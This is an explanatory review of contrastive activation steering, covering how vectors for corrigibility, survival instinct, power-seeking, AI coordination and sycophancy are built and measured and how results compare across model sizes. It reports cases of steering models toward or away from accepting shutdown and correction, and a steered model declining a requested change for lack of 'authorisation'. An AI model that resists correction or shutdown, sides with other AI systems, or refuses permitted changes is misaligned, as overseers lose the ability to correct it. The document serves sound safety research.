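# How well contrastive activation steering of values and dispositions works at different model sizes

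## What is contrastive activation steering?

Contrastive activation steering is a method for changing how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model is running, the user adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. To make the vector, the user runs the model on pairs of examples, one showing a disposition, such as telling people what they want to hear, and the other showing the opposite. The vector is the average difference between the activations on the two. Adding it should strengthen the disposition, and subtracting it should weaken it.

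Most later work uses a version called contrastive activation addition (CAA). *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) introduced it. CAA is attractive partly because it takes little compute. Building the vector for one behaviour took about five minutes on a single graphics processor, because the model only has to run forwards. Fine-tuning (training the model further) on a comparable set of questions took ten minutes on two processors. Users can also strengthen, weaken or reverse the steering at any time. Many of the dispositions researchers have tried to steer this way matter for AI safety, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and honesty.

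### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Its parameters are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards; a "7B" model has about 7 billion of them. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. Steering changes the activations but not the parameters.

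The models that researchers steer are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives the dimensions of some typical small models. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

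Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information from one token to another, and a second step that works on each token separately. Each step takes a token's current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it.

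This additive design makes steering possible. If a vector is added to the stream at layer 13, later layers process it as they would an earlier layer's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, so the added vector can keep influencing later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

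Adding a vector will have a sensible effect only if the disposition corresponds to something simple in the residual stream. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) states as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. If sycophancy has such a direction, moving the activations along it should change how sycophantic the output is and leave most other things unchanged.

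Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One claim is that a concept is a roughly constant offset between activations that have it and activations that lack it. Another is that a simple linear classifier can detect the concept in the activations. CAA relies on the first claim, and evidence for the second does not establish it. For example, a direction that is good for detecting honesty may not be good for producing it. The two claims are easy to confuse because the offset and the classifier are both stored as lists of numbers of the same length. Some concepts also need more than one direction. Models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which a single direction cannot capture.

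In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that the hypothesis may hold only over a limited range. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough step, so success on familiar prompts is weak evidence for the hypothesis. For a vector to keep working on prompts unlike those that produced it, something close to a stronger claim must be true, namely that one direction means the same thing everywhere in activation space.

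### How CAA works

CAA starts from questions with two possible answers. One of the corrigibility questions that Panickssery and colleagues used tells the model that its developers would like it to speak in more slang and less formal language, and asks: "Do you consent to this change?" Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. Here (A) matches the disposition and (B) opposes it. The procedure is then:

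1. Collect a few hundred such questions about one disposition.
2. Make two copies of each question. Append the letter of the matching answer to one copy and the letter of the opposite answer to the other. The two copies form a contrast pair, identical except for the last letter.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, and average these differences over all the questions. The result is the steering vector.
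5. To steer, scale the vector by a number called the multiplier and add it to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

In symbols, the steering vector at layer L is

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big]$$

where D is the set of questions, p is a question, c⁺ and c⁻ are its matching and opposite answer letters, and a_L is the residual stream at the answer letter. Steering replaces each activation x at that layer with

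$$x' = x + \alpha\, v_L$$

where α is the multiplier. A negative α pushes the other way.

The letter "A" has no connection to corrigibility by itself, but attention can bring the text of the answer it stands for into the activation at that letter. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by having Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after each letter. The model typically justified the answer that the letter stood for, even when it was a sycophantic answer that the model would not normally give. The activation at the letter therefore seems to hold some information about the behaviour that follows.

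A toy example shows why the differences are averaged. Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of 4,096, and there were only two questions. On the first question, the activations are (5, 3, 1) after the corrigible letter and (3, 2, 1) after the other letter, a difference of (2, 1, 0). On the second, they are (4, 0, 6) and (2, 1, 6), a difference of (2, −1, 0). The third number depends on the question but is the same within each pair, so subtraction removes it. The second number goes up in one pair and down in the other because it reflects something peculiar to each question, perhaps how formal the matching answer sounds. Averaging the two differences cancels it, leaving (2, 0, 0).

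With a multiplier of 1.5, steering adds (3, 0, 0), so an activation of (1, 4, 2) becomes (4, 4, 2). With a multiplier of −1, the original activation becomes (−1, 4, 2).

The peculiarities of real questions do not cancel exactly when averaged. If they are independent of one another, what remains shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Panickssery and colleagues built their corrigibility vector from 290 questions, which would reduce the remainder about seventeenfold compared with a single pair. But averaging does not remove anything that accompanies the disposition in every question. If the matching answer were always (A), the vector would partly encode the choice of (A), and steering with it would raise that letter's score whatever the question was about. Tan and colleagues guard against this by assigning the letters at random. Subtler patterns, such as a politer tone in all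 the corrigible answers, are harder to notice and balance.

Researchers choose the layer by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer for many of the question sets was 14 in Gemma 2 2B, 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B and 30 in Llama 2 70B.

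Two findings from Panickssery and colleagues may explain why steering works best at intermediate layers. When they projected the recorded activations onto two dimensions, the activations from early layers separated only by answer letter, A or B. Separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the model, and for refusal it appeared suddenly, between layers 9 and 10. They also found that a vector taken from layer 13 lost most of its effect when they added it at about layer 17 or later. They suggest that by then the model may already have used the relevant information.

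Papers differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt, whereas Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token. Papers also differ in how they scale the vector, which matters more for comparisons. The residual stream vector gets longer as it passes through the layers, so a multiplier of 1 can be a small change at one layer and a large change at another. Raj therefore also reports the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer.

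### The dispositions and where the questions come from

Most of the questions come from the model-written evaluations, a collection Anthropic released in 2022. It covers more than 100 traits and behaviours, with about 1,000 questions for each, and a language model wrote most of the questions. But for CAA, Panickssery and colleagues drew mainly on a human-written part of the same release, which deals with risks from advanced AI.

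The dispositions have no official definitions beyond the questions in each set. The short definitions below follow the one-line instructions that Tan and colleagues wrote for each set and the scoring guides that Panickssery and colleagues gave GPT-4 for grading free-form answers.

| Disposition | An answer shows it when it... | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | puts agreeing with the user ahead of honesty and accuracy | A user describes their background or politics, then asks which view the model shares |
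| Corrigibility | accepts correction, or a change to the model's goals | Developers propose a change and ask for consent |
| Power-seeking | favours gaining more power and influence | Someone offers the model an influential role |
| Survival instinct | favours avoiding shutdown | Developers say they are about to unplug the model |
| Honesty | is truthful, even where a falsehood is common or convenient | A factual question invites a popular misconception |

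Some of these labels need care, because they can cover different behaviors. Corrigibility, for example, has several versions, depending on whether the proposed new goal is safer than the old one, more dangerous, or neither. Panickssery and colleagues use the neutral version. A model that accepted every change, including the dangerous ones, would also be corrigible, but few people want that kind of corrigibility.

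"Survival instinct" has opposite signs in two papers, so a reader who goes by the label alone would get the sign of the effect wrong in one of them. Tan and colleagues use the wish to avoid shutdown as the positive direction, as the name suggests. Panickssery and colleagues use acceptance of shutdown. Their "positive" prompt instructs the model to be happy about being turned off, and they give the top score to answers that express comfort with deactivation. In a sample answer produced after adding their survival instinct vector, the model tells the developers to go ahead and unplug it.

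Of these dispositions, honesty is the one that existing tests match least closely. Researchers mostly test it with TruthfulQA, a separate benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Panickssery and colleagues also built their own test set for hallucination, meaning made-up information. Both measure whether answers are true, whereas honesty in the strict sense is about whether a model's answer agrees with its own internal representation of the facts. A model can therefore be honest but mistaken, or give a true answer that contradicts its internal representation.

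A more basic limitation of all these questions is that choosing an answer letter is a proxy for a disposition. A model that outputs the letter for "I consent to this change" has not actually accepted a change, because nobody tried to make one. One of the power-seeking questions offers the model influence over life-and-death decisions about patients. The model's answer shows which of two paragraphs it favours, but gives little direct evidence of what it would do with real access to a hospital's systems.

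The proxy is still reasonable to use because the letters give an exact score without a judge. Tan and colleagues confirmed that "A" and "B" are consistently the two highest-scoring tokens on these prompts, so comparing them is meaningful. They also cite earlier findings that letter choices generally agree with free-form answers, though they accept that free-form text is what ultimately matters. It seems fair to treat letter results as a first screen. A vector that cannot shift the letter scores will probably not do much else, but one that can may have changed only how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

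### Related methods

CAA belongs to a family of methods that emerged in 2023, and the early ones are now mostly of historical interest. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) started its literature search from three of the 2023 papers.

One of them is Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, whose activation addition method is the direct predecessor of CAA. Activation addition makes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". In the toy example above, that amounts to stopping after the first question and steering with (2, 1, 0), which includes that question's peculiarities. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes the single-pair form as sensitive to noise in the prompts.

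*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) works on a smaller part of the model. An attention step consists of many units called heads. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then shifted the outputs of only the heads where the classifier did best. One direction they tried was the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, which is also how CAA computes its direction.

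Steering with an average difference is one technique within the broader programme of representation engineering. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out to detect and control concepts such as honesty and power-seeking in a model's activations, using a range of techniques.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the most important recent relative of CAA. Making one requires only a plain-language description of a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes using one prompt to encourage the trait, another to discourage it, and a second model to discard replies that are incoherent or miss the trait. The vector is the average activation over the remaining replies to the encouraging prompt minus the average over those to the discouraging prompt. This is arithmetically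 very close to CAA, because an average of differences equals a difference of averages. However, CAA's pairs differ in one letter, so the question cancels exactly. Persona vectors come from whole replies, which are closer to how people use models but also differ in length, wording and much else.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public snapshots from its training. They found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished chat model. For these traits, at least, steering seems to work on directions that the model learned early and that later training adjusted but did not replace.

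### Why model size matters

CAA needs access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for models whose parameters are public. Small models are also much cheaper to run, so the method was developed on small open models. Turner and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Panickssery and colleagues evaluated CAA at 7 and 13 billion, although the Llama 2 family goes up to 70 billion. Tan and colleagues' main experiments used one model of 7 billion parameters and one of 14 billion, with some supplementary results at 2 and 70 billion, and they said that testing larger models would make their findings more reliable. In November 2026 Raj was still working with small models, comparing four of 7 to 8 billion parameters that were deliberately close in size so that size would not explain the differences between them.

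However, interest in steering dispositions such as corrigibility comes mostly from concern about much more capable models, and results may not carry over to them. A larger model usually has more layers and a wider residual stream, so the best layer to steer changes and a given multiplier no longer has the same effect. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some behaviours resist steering because the model represents what people regard as one behaviour as several separate ones. Larger models may split concepts more finely, in which case a vector averaged over all the questions could point between the parts.

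A larger model might instead be easier to steer, because it might represent "the user is wrong and I am agreeing anyway" as a cleaner direction than a small model does. We can't tell from the procedure alone whether steering gets easier or harder with size.

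## How is a steering effect measured, and when are two model sizes comparable?

Suppose a researcher adds a corrigibility vector to a 7B model and a 70B model, using the same multiplier, and the smaller model changes its answers more. The larger model might be harder to steer, but it might also have been fairly corrigible already, with little room to increase, or the vector might have been very small relative to its activations. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know how the researcher measured the effect and what they kept the same between the two models.

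### Measures that use the answer letters

Most results come from two-choice questions. The researcher records the model's logits for the two answer letters, with and without steering. If z⁺ is the logit of the matching answer and z⁻ that of the opposite answer, the logit difference is

$$d = z^+ - z^-$$

and the probability of the matching answer, counting only the two letters, is

$$p = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+}+e^{z^-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

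A logit difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

The simplest measure is the change in p, averaged over the test questions. Panickssery and colleagues report this average for 50 questions per behaviour. It is easy to read, but the probability scale compresses changes near 0 and 1, which causes the ceiling problem described below.

A coarser version counts how often the matching answer ranks first. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) both compare model sizes this way. The count changes only when an answer flips, so moving d from −0.1 to 0.1 adds one to the count, but the larger move from −3 to −1 adds nothing.

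Tan and colleagues use the change in the logit difference instead. They expect it to respond more linearly to changes in the activations, because it skips the final conversion to probabilities. Shi (2026) made the same choice in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of moral judgments, because probabilities would barely have moved even where the logits moved a lot. The model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples.

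The drawback is that a large logit change can make no visible difference. A gain of 2, from −6 to −4, only raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%. Logit changes may also not be comparable between models. If one model typically separates the two letters by 2 logits and another by 8, a gain of 1 is half the usual gap in the first model and an eighth of it in the second.

The score difference also doesn't show which kind of text changed. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) scored matching and opposing texts separately in Llama 2 7B Chat. When they subtracted a hallucination vector, the rescaled likelihood of truthful texts rose by 0.02 and that of made-up texts fell by 0.07, measured on the half of the texts where the unsteered model did worst. Steering therefore worked mostly by making the made-up texts less likely.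 That may be all a user wants, but it's a different result from making the model produce more true ones.

Tan and colleagues define steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit differences at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For example, if multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 gave average logit differences of −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the slope would be 1.5 logits per unit of multiplier. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

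A slope is a good summary only where the response is roughly straight, which is true only over a short range of multipliers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the response curves for a simplified model and checks them on eleven real ones. The total probability of words belonging to the target concept follows an S-curve as the multiplier rises. The probability of most individual words rises and then falls, peaking at a different multiplier for each prompt.

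The fitted slope therefore depends on the range of multipliers. Suppose multipliers of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gave logit differences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 0. The slope is 1.0 for the middle three points but 0.6 for all five. Two papers could report these two values as the steerability of the same vector in the same model. Papers also define "steerability" differently. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses it to cover both the size of the effect and its reliability.

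An average effect can hide questions on which steering pushed the model in the wrong direction. A vector that adds 1 logit on every question has the same average effect as one that adds 3 on half of them and subtracts 1 on the other half. Researchers therefore also report the share of questions that move the wrong way, which they call anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues count the questions on which steering lowers the logit difference, mostly at a multiplier of 1, while Tan and colleagues fit a slope to each question and check whether it is negative.

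This share doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a drop of 0.01 counts as much as a drop of 5. A share of about 50% is already at the bad end of the scale. A vector that only favoured the letter A would score 50%, because A is the matching answer in half the questions and the vector would push the other half the wrong way. But the share is useful for comparing models because it is less sensitive than the other measures to the researcher's choice of multiplier. While the response is roughly linear, doubling the multiplier doubles every change and reverses none.

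### Scores for free text

Measures based on answer letters can miss how a model behaves when it writes freely. In one example, Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and proposed a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when it had two answers to choose from, but when it wrote freely it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

The usual alternative is to have another model grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. They warn that the scores can change with the wording of the grading prompt, though the GPT-4 scores they checked by hand agreed well with their own ratings. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol score each answer from 0 to 4, without telling it which model had written the answer or whether that model was steered. Raj did not check the scores against human ratings.

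Hao and colleagues used Llama 3 70B Instruct to score behaviour and coherence separately, then multiplied the two scores. Multiplying lowers the score for gibberish, but it combines two outcomes that a reader may want to keep apart. A behaviour score of 8 with a coherence score of 3 gives the same 24 as a 4 with a 6. Llama 3 70B Instruct was also the larger of the two models they steered, so it might have given higher scores to text in its own style.

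A judge sees only the text the model happened to produce. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term thinking and had it complete a sentence in which a farsighted person chooses between a car now and a better one in a year. The model produced "latter", so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and most of the other likely words were also short-term. Random sampling could easily have produced a short-term word instead.

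The worst outputs may also be left out of the scoring. Raj compared answers in sets of three (negatively steered, unsteered and positively steered) and dropped 12 of 288 sets because at least one answer never ended. This was reasonable because such answers can't be graded, but scores for the remaining sets will slightly understate the damage from steering.

The most informative way to compare model sizes is probably to report the change in logit difference, the unsteered level and the share of anti-steerable examples, and to use judged text to check that the effect extends beyond the answer letters.

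### The ceiling problem

The same logit gain changes a probability by very different amounts depending on its starting value. The table shows the effect of a gain of 1.

| Probability before | Logit difference before | Probability after | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

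The model that starts at 0.50 gains about eight times as much probability as the one that starts at 0.95, so it looks more steerable, although steering moved their logits equally. If larger models in a family were more corrigible before steering, a chart of probability gains would show steering getting weaker with size even if it moved every model's logits by the same amount.

The starting probability can also affect the size of the gain within a single model. Panickssery and colleagues report that adding the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, a gain of 0.26. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) already told the model to be corrigible, the same vector raised it from 0.79 to 0.93, a gain of 0.14. In logits, both gains are about 1.3. The conversion is approximate because these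 are averages over 50 questions, but it suggests that the second gain was smaller because the prompt had already moved the probability closer to 1, not because it made the vector weaker.

The ceiling also makes steering downwards look more effective than steering upwards. A model at a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.87 if it loses 1 logit, but rises only to 0.98 if it gains 1. Ali and colleagues suggest that, for a similar reason, safety-trained chat models have more "space" to move away from refusal than towards it.

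Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that CAA adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present. Unsteered, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to help create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and gave advice on changing careers. With a refusal vector added at a multiplier of 1, it refused both requests, so its behaviour visibly changed only on the career prompt.

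### Why the same multiplier is not the same push

How far a given multiplier moves the model depends on the lengths of the vector and of the activations it joins. Raj's relative dose accounts for both:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r}$$

Here α is the multiplier, ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer.

Adding a steering vector of length 6 with a multiplier of 1 gives a relative dose of 6/30 = 0.20 in a model whose residual stream has a typical length of 30. In a model where the typical length is 90, the dose is 6/90, or about 0.07. The second model gets a third of the dose, so it would need a multiplier of 3 to match the first.

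In practice, each model gets its own vector, which may be longer in a model with longer activations because it is a difference between activations. If the second model's vector had length 18, a multiplier of 1 would give both models a dose of 0.20. So a reader cannot work out the mismatch in dose from the length of the stream alone.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this ratio in five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, steering concepts such as "Paris" rather than dispositions. At a multiplier of 1, the relative dose ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to size. This variation contributed to an apparent rise in steerability with size under a common method that combines raw multipliers, a fixed layer and the probability of a single token. The rise disappeared when they corrected any one of the three.

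The mismatch can be much larger between families. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed multipliers of 5 to 25, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 100 to 250. It links the gap to Qwen's larger activation norms. Shi gave a Qwen and a Llama model of about these sizes the same relative dose, using multipliers of 60 and 2 respectively, and found similar effects.

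These multipliers are much larger than the 1 or 2 typical of CAA, partly because Shi first rescales the vector to length 1, so the multiplier equals the length of what gets added. CAA vectors usually keep something close to their original length. A multiplier of 60 in one paper may therefore be a weaker intervention than a multiplier of 2 in another.

The problem persists within a single model family, where *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activations lengthen with depth at different rates in different models. Compressing a model may also affect activation length. Shi reports a typical stream length of about 430 in a Qwen model stored at 4-bit precision, against about 50 in uncompressed models. Researchers often compress the largest models to fit them on their hardware, which could easily distort size comparisons based on raw multipliers.

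Relative dose is a clear improvement, but it has limits. Raj divides by an average length, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's own activation, so the two methods treat unusually long or short activations differently. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues caution that equal relative doses may not have equal functional effects. For example, two models might differ in how much of the stream's length lies in directions that later layers barely use.

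One way round this is to measure the dose by its effect on the model. In one control experiment, Raj measured how far steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about other behaviours, then scaled random vectors until they caused the same disruption. Raj used this method to compare vectors within one model. Using it to match two model sizes seems a natural extension, and would answer the slightly different question of how much the target behaviour moves for a given amount of general disruption.

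### What else has to match

The steering layer needs to be tuned for each model. The same layer number is clearly wrong for models with different depths, and the same fraction of the depth can also fail. Raj found that the best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B.

Wu and colleagues show that the choice of layer and strength can change how model sizes compare. When they steered all five Qwen3 models at two-thirds of their depth, the share of concepts that passed their tests of successful steering was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. When they chose the layer and strength for each model on a separate set of concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The first set of results therefore gives the misleading impression that steering collapses in the larger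 models. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth.

It is important to choose the layer on different questions from those used to measure the effect. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the best result on the same questions, that result will be partly due to chance, and more so in a deeper model because there are more layers to try. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layers on their test questions. Raj used separate questions, and the average gain was almost identical on the two sets (0.125 and 0.124), so the bias may be small, at least with a few hundred questions.

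Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they used one constant multiplier when searching for the best layer, which could favour layers where that multiplier suits the activations. A thorough search would vary the layer and the multiplier together.

The multipliers tested on each model have to extend past the one that works best. If the largest multiplier tried gives the best result, an even larger one may do better. A range wide enough for a small model may be too narrow for a large one.

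The models should also match in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant and directly changes dispositions such as refusal and corrigibility. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would mix the effect of post-training with that of size. Even a matched family doesn't isolate size perfectly because, as Wu and colleagues note, the sizes come from separate training runs that may differ in data and method.

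### Effect at a fixed dose, or best achievable effect?

"Is the larger model harder to steer?" can mean two things. It can mean that the same dose has less effect, or that the most anyone can achieve at an acceptable cost is smaller. Here are made-up numbers for which the two answers disagree:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gain at a relative dose of 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Largest dose before the text deteriorates too much | 0.15 | 0.40 |
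| Logit gain at that dose | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The larger model responds less at a given steering strength, but it tolerates much greater strength, so it can be steered further.

Hao and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. In Llama 3 8B, the share of matching answers rose until the steering multiplier reached about 2, then fell. In Llama 3 70B, it kept rising until about 6. They describe the 70B curve as the 8B curve stretched sideways, with the same peak height. Comparing the models at a multiplier of 2 would make the larger one look more resistant to steering, but comparing their peaks would show no difference.

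Because they varied raw multipliers, some or all of the stretch could come from a smaller relative dose in the larger model. This affects only the fixed-dose comparison, because rescaling the multiplier can stretch a curve sideways without changing the height of its peak. The best achievable effect is therefore easier to compare across papers that scale their vectors differently, if each paper covers a wide enough range of multipliers.

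It does require deciding how much loss of ability is acceptable. Raj picks the multiplier that gives the largest behavioural gain while keeping the loss on three ability tests within a set limit. Another option is to hold the steering effect fixed and compare the losses. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does this for different steering methods. It tunes each one to the same average score for a concept, then compares how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary text and answering exam questions. The same design would work for model sizes.

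Comparing model sizes at a fixed dose is more useful for studying how models represent dispositions, while comparing their best achievable effects is more useful for anyone who wants to use steering as a safety tool, since they can increase the multiplier.

### A checklist for claims about size

- Is the effect in probabilities, flipped answers or logits? If it isn't in logits, how strongly did each model show the behaviour before steering?
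- Does the paper give the relative dose, or at least the lengths of the vector and the residual stream?
- Did the researchers choose the layer separately for each model, using questions that they left out of the final test?
- Did the range of multipliers go past the peak in every model, including the largest?
- Do the models share a family, a type of post-training and a numerical precision?
- Is the claim about a fixed dose or the best achievable effect? If it is about the best effect, what cost did the researchers allow?
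- What share of inputs moved the wrong way?
- If a model graded free text, did anyone check its scores against human ratings, and what happened to answers that were incoherent or never ended?
- How many model sizes and test questions does the claim rest on? With 50 questions, a single flipped answer moves the result by 2 percentage points.

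## How far does steering move corrigibility, power-seeking and similar dispositions?

On two-choice questions, steering typically changes the probability of a corrigible or power-seeking answer by 0.1 to 0.3. A plain written instruction changes it by about as much, and users can combine the two. Steering has a less consistent effect on the text that models write.

### The founding experiment

Panickssery and colleagues published the first broad test of CAA in December 2023. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely, on seven behaviours: corrigibility, survival instinct, AI coordination (siding with other AI systems over people), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others in the same format.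 They scaled the seven vectors to the same length, so at any one layer a multiplier of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for every behaviour.

The table gives the average probability of the matching answer at three multipliers.

| | 7B: −1 | 7B: 0 | 7B: +1 | 13B: −1 | 13B: 0 | 13B: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
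| AI coordination | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The 13B model's survival instinct score rose from 0.35 to 0.63. A high score in this study means accepting shutdown, so the model became more willing to be turned off.

In the 13B model, adding a vector had a much larger effect than subtracting it. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the average by about 1.3 logits, while subtracting it lowered the average by only 0.5. For AI coordination, the figures were 0.8 and 0.1. The compression of probabilities near 0 and 1 doesn't explain this gap, since it remains in logits. The 7B model's corrigibility moved about equally in both directions (1.7 up and 2.0 down), so raising a disposition isn't always easier than lowering it. The direction still matters for safety, because subtracting the AI coordination vector would have done almost nothing to make the 13B model side less with other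 AI systems.

A multiplier of 1 may mean a different relative steering strength in each model, so the two halves of the table don't isolate the effect of model size. The 13B results may also understate what steering can do, because they come from layer 13 and the best layer for that model was usually 14 or 15.

### Steering compared with written instructions

Panickssery and colleagues also gave the 13B model system prompts that described the behaviour they wanted. For corrigibility, they told it to always be willing to accept correction or change.

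| | Neither | Prompt only | Steering only | Both | Expected if logit gains add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AI coordination | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Steering beat the prompt on three of these four behaviours and did clearly worse on myopic reward. The last column is a rough estimate of their combined effect, based on the study's averages. It converts the prompt's gain and the vector's gain to logits, adds them to the starting value and converts back. The estimates are very close to the measured results, which suggests that the prompt and the vector work largely independently.

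A prompt that opposed the corrigibility vector removed most of its effect, at least at this strength. Telling the model never to let users change it barely lowered corrigibility by itself, from 0.57 to 0.53, but adding the vector then raised the probability only to 0.59, a gain of about 0.2 logits instead of 1.3. The vectors for survival instinct and AI coordination had roughly their usual effect under opposing prompts, raising the scores from 0.26 to 0.54 and from 0.22 to 0.43. However, 50 questions are too few to be sure of the size of the difference.

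The comparison with prompting probably favors steering a little. The researchers tried several prompts but acknowledge that more work on the wording might have produced a stronger one.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

A comparison with fine-tuning used two copies of the 7B model, one trained to choose the matching answers and the other to choose the opposite answers. Both were trained on the same questions that had produced the vectors, and each was then tested with and without steering.

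On the answer letters, steering nearly equalled fine-tuning for two of the three main dispositions. Corrigibility reached 0.91 with steering and 0.93 with fine-tuning, and AI coordination reached 0.75 and 0.80. For survival instinct, fine-tuning was well ahead, at 0.82 against 0.62. When the models wrote freely and GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10, fine-tuning did better on all three:

| | Unmodified | Steered | Fine-tuned | Both |
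|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Adding steering to fine-tuning helped with only some behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues report that the combination pushed free text further in both directions than fine-tuning alone for three of the seven behaviours, and by their scores corrigibility is one of the three. They did not tune the fine-tuning settings, so steering might have added even less after better training.

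Combining training with steering sometimes gave strange results. In the copy trained to refuse, adding the refusal vector lowered the refusal score from 5.34 to 4.42. In the copy trained against corrigibility, adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible letter from 0.19 to 0.37, but subtracting it also raised the probability, to 0.26.

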